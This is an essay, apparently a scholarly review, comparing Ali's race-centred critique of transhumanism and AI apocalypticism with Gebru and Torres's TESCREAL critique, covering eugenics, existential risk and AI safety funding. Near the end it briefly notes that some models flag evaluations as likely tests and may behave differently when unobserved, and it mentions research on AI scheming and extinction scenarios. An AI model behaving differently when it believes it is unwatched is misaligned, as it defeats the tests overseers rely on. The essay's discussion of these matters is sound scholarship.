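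Some of the other examples are weaker. Torres quotes Yudkowsky's answer to someone who asked how he would design a eugenics programme, then concedes that it was a fictional exercise. Torres also concedes that some longtermists reject these views, and claims only that influential members have expressed, promoted or tolerated them. The quotations support that limited claim. The *First Monday* paper goes further and calls the attitudes "pervasive". Supporting this would require some measure of how common they are, because anyone who searches decades of messages from a large online community for offensive remarks will find some. Ali, by contrast, counts how many transhumanists are white but has much less evidence of what they think about race.

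### Where Ali's account differs

Ali hardly uses eugenics in his critique. *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* mentions it in a note on Nietzsche. It doesn't appear in the abstract of *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness*, and his later argument about existential risk doesn't depend on it. The argument in his longer chapter doesn't depend on Galton or Huxley either.

This is a little odd, because one of his main examples of White Crisis is Lothrop Stoddard, a prominent eugenicist. Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* warned that white people were losing ground to faster-growing populations elsewhere. Fear of "dysgenic" breeding has the same form, with intelligence in place of race, and eugenicists often treated the two as one problem. If Ali had traced Stoddard's ties to the eugenics movement, he would have found a historical link between fear of white decline and the circles in which Huxley developed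 transhumanism. Huxley's rejection of racism would still have been an obstacle, but Ali doesn't develop this kind of connection, which his account badly needs.

Part of the reason may be that Ali sets aside Bonnett's point about the white masses. Eugenicists acted on fear of the masses at home as well as of colonised peoples. Finland sterilised more than 55,000 people between 1951 and 1970, and a theory centred on Europe's treatment of non-Europeans doesn't readily explain why. Gebru and Torres can explain it, because they treat racism as one prejudice among several, along with ableism, classism and sexism. Their account can also include Peter Singer, a leading effective altruist who argued in a 1985 book that it can be right to kill some severely disabled infants. Torres calls this eugenics of the darkest sort. That overstates the case, since Singer wasn't proposing to improve the population's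 heredity, but the passage raises a question about disability that Ali's framework barely addresses.

Ali argues that race organises the modern world and that the other hierarchies have to be understood in relation to it. This lets him start his history in 1492, nearly four centuries before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Torres's history of eugenics also briefly covers the period before Galton, describing an Enlightenment theory that all humans were originally white and that other races had "degenerated", which Europeans used to justify slavery. But Torres soon moves on to Galton, whom Ali would probably regard as a late development.

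The two critiques also differ over who is responsible. Gebru and Torres name people, quote them and trace funding, so a reader can check whether Bostrom wrote a sentence or Tallinn made an investment. Ali describes a structure that persists whatever its members intend. A single misreading or an apology would weaken his account less, but it is much harder to check.

Ali's response to David Golumbia makes the difference clearer. Golumbia's 2019 essay connected enthusiasm for AGI with white supremacists and their preoccupation with IQ. In his article on political theology, Ali turns from such overt racism to mainstream liberalism, which he thinks also upholds a racial order. He doesn't apply this point to TESCREAL, but if he did, he might consider the 1996 email less important than the respectable FAQ that condemns racism, because he doesn't think that sincere anti-racist beliefs place anyone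 outside the racial order. On this view, Torres's search for shocking quotations could mislead readers into thinking that the problem would disappear along with the people who wrote them.

Torres comes close to Ali's position once. In the first article of the Truthdig series, they predict that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, white supremacy would become even more entrenched. They take their description of white supremacy from the philosopher Charles Mills, whom Ali also cites. But Torres lists this as one of several harmful effects, including lost liberty and greater inequality, whereas Ali sees preserving white dominance as the main thing that transhumanism does.

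### Objections to the argument from eugenics

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat these shared assumptions as a single ideology. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

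Brennan also doubts that the ideas are as dangerous as Torres suggests. Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than giving an unimaginably large number of people a barely noticeable discomfort in their eyes. Brennan answers that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these ideas.

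Brennan doesn't discuss eugenics, and the criticism only slightly weakens the genealogy, since ideologies with a common ancestor can disagree about almost anything. It is a stronger objection when Torres blames people for what others in related ideologies did. Someone who gives money for malaria nets and reads LessWrong is "linked to" two of the ideologies, but that is far too weak a connection to make them responsible for the Extropians' emails. A milder form of the criticism applies to Ali. He groups together the libertarian and progressive wings of one movement, which is easier to defend than grouping seven ideologies, but he also tends to treat people who disagree as parts of a single project.

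A more basic objection is that an idea's origins don't decide whether it is true or good. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression partly to study heredity, but that is no reason to stop using them. The objection would be decisive if Gebru and Torres meant that AGI is bad because transhumanism began among eugenicists, but they are also asking why people want to build AGI, and history is a good way to answer that. To support their moral charge, they need to show that something objectionable has survived, so the charge depends mostly on evidence about current attitudes. Ali faces the same objection about colonial origins. He answers it with his idea of algorithmic racism, which needs evidence from the present just as much.

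Defenders of enhancement can also distinguish forcing people from letting them choose. The British Academy's talk describes eugenics as inherently coercive, and on that definition a parent who selects an embryo isn't practising it. Torres replies that a liberal programme would become illiberal in practice, and can cite Savulescu, who once argued that moral enhancement should be mandatory. One philosopher's proposal is weak evidence for a prediction about whole societies. Still, the defence works better for some enhancements than for others. A couple who want to spare their child a painful disease are acting for the child's sake. MacAskill has suggested that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability could keep technological progress going in a shrinking population. The main aim there is to benefit society, as it was for Galton, even if nobody is forced to take part.

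Ali's case against enhancement doesn't depend on the state forcing anyone. He asks what happens to people who decline it, such as Muslims with religious objections, and this is where he could help Gebru and Torres most. These people may have a legal right to refuse but be severely disadvantaged for doing so, and so might deaf parents who don't want a hearing child, or anyone content with an ordinary lifespan.

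## Apocalypse, existential risk and what each critique recommends

Ali and the later critics are most alike when they write about the end of the world. Both hold that people who expect intelligent machines to save humanity and people who expect the machines to destroy it share a way of thinking that resembles religion. Ali developed his version by criticising Robert Geraci, the scholar who had studied the resemblance most closely.

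### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

An apocalypse was originally a text in which God reveals hidden things, but most people now use the word for the end of the world. Apocalypticism is the belief that this end is near. Millennialism is the belief that an earthly paradise will follow the end of the present age. The two beliefs often occur together, as they did in the Panacea Society, a small religious community in Bedford. Ali spoke at a 2018 symposium held in the Society's former home. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reports that the Society's last member died in 2012, having spent most of her life waiting for Jesus to return. She expected to live forever in the Garden of Eden, which the Society located in Bedford.

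Geraci found a similar pattern in popular science books about robots and AI, especially those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and named it Apocalyptic AI. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies that can live there. Moravec and Kurzweil have an equivalent for each. They are frustrated that biological minds learn slowly and die. They look forward to a world of computation that will spread through the universe, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", and they expect people to enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

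The order of events matches too. In the Christian version, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. In the AI version, technology makes a paradise for human beings before machines replace biological life. Thelot (2026) draws on this comparison in *The AI Apocalypse* to describe the "techno-utopian dream" of escaping the body.

### Ali's two objections

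Ali accepts much of this account but thinks it leaves out race. Geraci says that only the mind matters in Apocalyptic AI, not the body. Ali replies that human bodies have skin, which is one of the main markers of race. A future without bodies may look neutral mainly to people whose bodies are already treated as the standard. Ali also asks whom Geraci means by "our" in the phrase "our traditionally religious concerns". He found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted.

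Ali's other objection is to how Geraci treats Islam. Geraci discusses the Islamic world as a source of ideas, such as alchemy and the homunculus, an artificial human, but Ali thinks he overlooks its role as Christian Europe's enemy. Following the historian Tomaž Mastnak, Ali argues that Christian Europe came to see itself as a single community largely by defining itself against Muslims, whom it regarded as a military threat. At various times Christians identified Saladin, the Prophet Muhammad or Muslims in general with the Antichrist, the great enemy in Christian accounts of the last days. Geraci mentions the role of technology in the war against the Antichrist, but doesn't say who Christians thought the Antichrist was.

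Geraci and Robinson called Ali's criticism a "powerful remonstrance" that showed how much critical race theory mattered to their field. But it doesn't refute Geraci's main finding, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's story has the structure of an apocalypse whether or not Geraci mentions race. To show that leaving out race undermines Geraci's explanation, Ali needs evidence that hostility to Muslims or other non-white people helped shape the story, and he looks for it in the Middle Ages.

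### From the Crusades to Kurzweil

Ali starts with the Crusades, which began in 1095. Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who died in 1202, shared the crusaders' view of the world and identified Saladin as an Antichrist figure. Joachim divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, the last of which was a spiritual age still to come. Columbus held Joachimite views and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help free Jerusalem from the Muslims. His voyages began the colonial order. Ali's account ends with Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

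Up to Columbus, the links concern what particular people believed, and historians can document them. Ali relies on David Noble and Carol Delaney for Columbus's beliefs. He also has good evidence that hostility to Islam affected how Spaniards thought about the Americas. In 1550 and 1551, Bartolomé de las Casas and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda debated at Valladolid how indigenous Americans should be treated. Mastnak, whom Ali quotes, found that "the Turk" helped to organise both men's reasoning about whether indigenous Americans were fully human. Sepúlveda had already published an exhortation to war against the Turks in 1529.

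The evidence linking Columbus to AI is different in kind because it consists of analogies. Ali cites the physicist Richard Jones, who hears "the echoes of Joachimite prophecies" in Kurzweil's title, and in 2019 he cited the futurist Kevin Kelly, who remarked that people talking about information could be talking about the Holy Spirit. These analogies don't show that Kurzweil took anything from Joachim, let alone that he had Islam in mind.

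A middle route is to claim a very general influence, but this causes Ali a problem. He cites the historian Norman Cohn, who thought Joachim's the most influential prophetic scheme in Europe until Hegel, Comte and Marx, and adds that the three-stage pattern survives in all of them. Ali then says that the mixture of race, religion, war and apocalypse around Joachim "seems to imply" a similar mixture in the movements that descend from him, including Apocalyptic AI. By that reasoning, the mixture should also be present in Marxism and in the many anticolonial movements that learned from Marx. SSRC's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026) raises a similar objection to Gebru and Torres, arguing that eugenics was such an ordinary part of early twentieth-century science that a link to it is too common to discredit a movement. If Cohn is right, the same objection applies to Joachim's influence, which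 was at least as common.

### Ali on existential risk

Ali makes his claim about existential risk cautiously. In his introduction, he wants to explore the possibility that Apocalyptic AI and the accompanying talk of existential risk are a strategy, "albeit possibly one that is merely rhetorical", for maintaining white hegemony as non-white people increasingly contest it. He is firmer in the conclusion, where he writes that Apocalyptic AI "should at least be seen as a rhetorical strategy" for maintaining hegemony. He does not say in either place that anyone invented the danger.

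Ali's argument depends on using "the world" to mean the colonial order with the West at its centre. People who benefit from that order may experience a challenge to it, the White Crisis of his earlier argument, as the end of everything. By talking about humanity's extinction, they can then present their own fear as everybody's and cast themselves as rescuers. He writes of "white saviors" who have set themselves the task of solving existential risk, a problem "arguably of their own making".

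Ali's example of the saviours is a March 2017 article in the British edition of *Wired*, "Earth's Guardians", with a photograph of six people, all white Europeans. One photograph is weak evidence. His remark about a problem of their own making is stronger, since Musk warned about AI and then helped to found OpenAI, but that criticism would apply equally wherever the founders came from.

It is also unclear how the warnings would maintain white dominance. Some people who give them, including Yudkowsky, want AI research to stop. That would restrain some of the richest companies in the United States, which seems unlikely to protect Western power. Ali could reply that he is talking about rhetoric, not policy, but then he would need to say what the rhetoric has achieved.

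### AI in God's place

By 2024 Ali was writing less about warnings and more about AI itself. He begins with Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member, who defined the sovereign as whoever can decide to suspend the law. Schmitt also held that modern theories of the state had given the lawgiver the place that theology once gave to God, which Ali calls "the God-spot". From the theorist Jared Hickman, Ali takes the idea that colonialism moved the struggle over divine authority down to Earth, where white people tried to take that authority for themselves, rather than replacing religion with secular reason.

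Ali then returns to his earlier argument that whiteness is moving up from the human to the transhuman and the posthuman, adding that for his purposes this "means into AI". Because God stood at the top of the old ranking of beings, Ali sees whiteness as trying to take God's place by becoming AI. He warns that some people are preparing this new "god" to watch over human beings, sort them and even exterminate them.

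The argument fits mind uploading much better than it fits the AI that companies sell. Moravec and Kurzweil hoped that people would become machines, but hardly anyone expects to become a commercial chatbot, and the owners of a powerful system remain separate from it. Ali mentions a rival view, from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, in which white people keep the position of the human and machines take over that of the subhuman. Their view seems to describe software that people buy to do their work more naturally.

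Ali illustrates power above the law with the United States and China, which he says have blocked a United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons. This example is also awkward for his argument, because if China can occupy the God-spot too, the place isn't reserved for whiteness.

### Utopia and extinction in the TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres reach a similar view of AI prophecy without reference to the Crusades. In the public conversation that Truthdig hosted, Gebru called the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". She said that in both stories the same people appoint themselves humanity's guardians, who will build the machine that saves everyone and protect everyone from the machine that goes wrong. Her example was Musk, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and soon afterwards announced his own AI company.

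Gebru described the bundle as "basically a secular religion" that suits large corporations and the billionaires who fund it. A billionaire who believes it needn't give up his fortune or worry much about racial discrimination in his factory, because he thinks he is saving humanity. In their *First Monday* paper, she and Torres argue that companies also use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru gave Truthdig's audience the example of OpenAI, which asked the US Congress for regulation and then said it might have to leave the European Union when regulators there acted. Talk of an all-knowing machine also draws attention away from a company's ordinary use of data and labour, which existing agencies could regulate.

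The word "religion" is less important to Gebru and Torres's argument than to Ali's. They could replace it with "ideology" and keep their argument, whereas Ali thinks that Christian hostility to Islam is part of the content of AI futurism.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is a difficult case for their account. Gebru said that he had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, and that he changed his mind about extinction after talking to Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. She wondered whether scientists like him want to feel important. Perhaps some do, but Bengio may have found an argument convincing, and a critic has to answer that argument to explain why he is wrong.

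### Is the danger real?

In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres sets aside Bostrom's broad definition of "existential risk", which includes losing a future full of digital posthumans (as many as 10^58, by Bostrom's estimate). Torres thinks people needn't care about that loss, but agrees that they should care about the danger that everyone dies, if that danger is plausible.

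They think AGI is not an existential risk because there is "no plausible account" of how it could cause human extinction. Bostrom imagined microscopic factories producing nerve gas all over the world at once. Yudkowsky imagined artificial bacteria that would hide in everyone's blood and kill them all at the same moment. If defenders reply that a superintelligence would find methods beyond our understanding, Torres calls this an appeal to magic, which nobody can reason about. Defenders may also argue that even a tiny chance of extinction matters because so much is at stake. Torres compares them to someone who gives a mugger $5 because the mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe.

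The comparison with the mugger works against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but many people who worry about AI think the probability of catastrophe is far from tiny. The charge of magic is weaker, because a beginner playing a chess champion can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

The chess analogy has limits. A chess champion is trying to win, and the rules let one side do so. An AGI could kill everyone only if it pursued a goal that conflicts with human survival and had the physical means to achieve it. Torres is right to ask for evidence of both, even if it is unreasonable to demand the exact method in advance.

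Ali leaves less room for evidence of that kind, writing that the lens for judging whether an AI apocalypse is possible or plausible is political, and "not philosophical, theological, or scientific". That can't be right for a question about what machines can do. Insurance companies profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Even if every warning about AI came from anxiety over white decline, someone would still have to test the models to find out whether the warnings were correct.

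### Money and attention

The critics have a better reply, that even if the danger is real, motives still influence which dangers get money and attention. In Truthdig, Torres objects that the warnings distract people from the harm AI companies are doing now, especially to marginalised communities. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones.

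Ali had already considered this argument in 2019, as made by Carrico and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He was sympathetic but found it insufficient, and objected that Floridi, like Carrico, put capitalism before race. Profit may explain why a company prefers to talk about distant dangers, but it doesn't fully explain whose present troubles the company overlooks.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Serena Oduro, 2026) joins the two lines of criticism by combining Gebru and Torres's history with the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist of colonialism on whom Ali also draws. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly due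 to their definitions, because they counted most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety.

These figures don't fit a simple claim that talk of extinction distracted researchers from ethics. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, although their share fell at the machine learning and language conferences. Only 28 of the safety papers were about the topics closest to catastrophe, such as scheming by AI systems or biological weapons. Most were about the inner workings of models, ways of attacking them, or training them to behave. If talk of extinction attracted researchers to safety, most of them ended up working on these other safety topics. Counting conference papers also doesn't measure where funding went.

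Company policies are better evidence for the critics. The leading developers publish frameworks that specify which dangers require them to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and that most have no such trigger for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Under most of the frameworks, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing would not set off the company's emergency procedures. The companies chose which harms count as emergencies, though they could say that the law already forbids discrimination. When an interviewer asked Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter", which is true, although they still matter a good deal now.

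### What each critique recommends

Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and build well-defined systems for particular tasks. Engineers normally test a product by specifying what it is for and the conditions in which it should work. Nobody can write that specification for a system that is supposed to do everything, so Gebru and Torres conclude that AGI can't be properly tested for safety. Vague definitions of AGI make testing harder still. OpenAI's definition, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, covers systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but OpenAI doesn't specify which work.

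Gebru and Torres are at least half right. Evaluators can test a general system for a particular dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, but they can't list everything the system might do, so a good result gives only limited reassurance. Some models' output during an evaluation also identifies it as a likely test, and these models may behave differently when they don't detect one. Gebru and Torres's position is close to that of Yudkowsky, who also wants nobody to build AGI for now, though they reject most of his reasons.

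Narrow systems can do harm too, and Gebru's examples include face recognition that leads to false accusations. In the Truthdig conversation, she therefore also proposed that companies disclose their training data, get people's consent before using their work, and stop exploiting the workers who label and filter the data. Regulators could adopt these rules without taking a position on TESCREAL.

Ali gives regulators much less to work with. He suggests that AI may itself be colonial, and not just a tool of colonial interests, which raises the "vexing question" of whether anyone can decolonise it. If nobody can, better data and fairer rules won't be enough. He traces AI to computation, and computation to an idea of rationality that Europeans defined in opposition to race. Like his earlier argument about the colonial origins of computing, this applies to every computer, so it is unclear how much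 he wants people to reject.

Ali is more useful on a danger that Gebru and Torres's proposal would miss. In 2019 he suggested that the real threat might be less "Apocalyptic AI" than "Apocalyptic IA", or intelligence augmentation, in which smart technologies turn people into cyborgs more subtly than the Extropians had in mind. A brain implant can be well defined and pass every test, yet still leave people who refuse it at a disadvantage.

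Ali ends the 2024 article with the Butlerian Jihad, a war in the backstory of Frank Herbert's science fiction novel *Dune* in which human beings rise up against thinking machines and afterwards forbid anyone to build them. Ali offers this as a sketch of the right attitude to AI, writing that when the machine launches its crusades, "the wretched of the earth respond with ...". But the novel is an awkward guide, because its characters replace AI with intelligence augmentation and eugenics. They train people to work as human computers, and a religious order runs a secret breeding programme over many generations to produce a superhuman.
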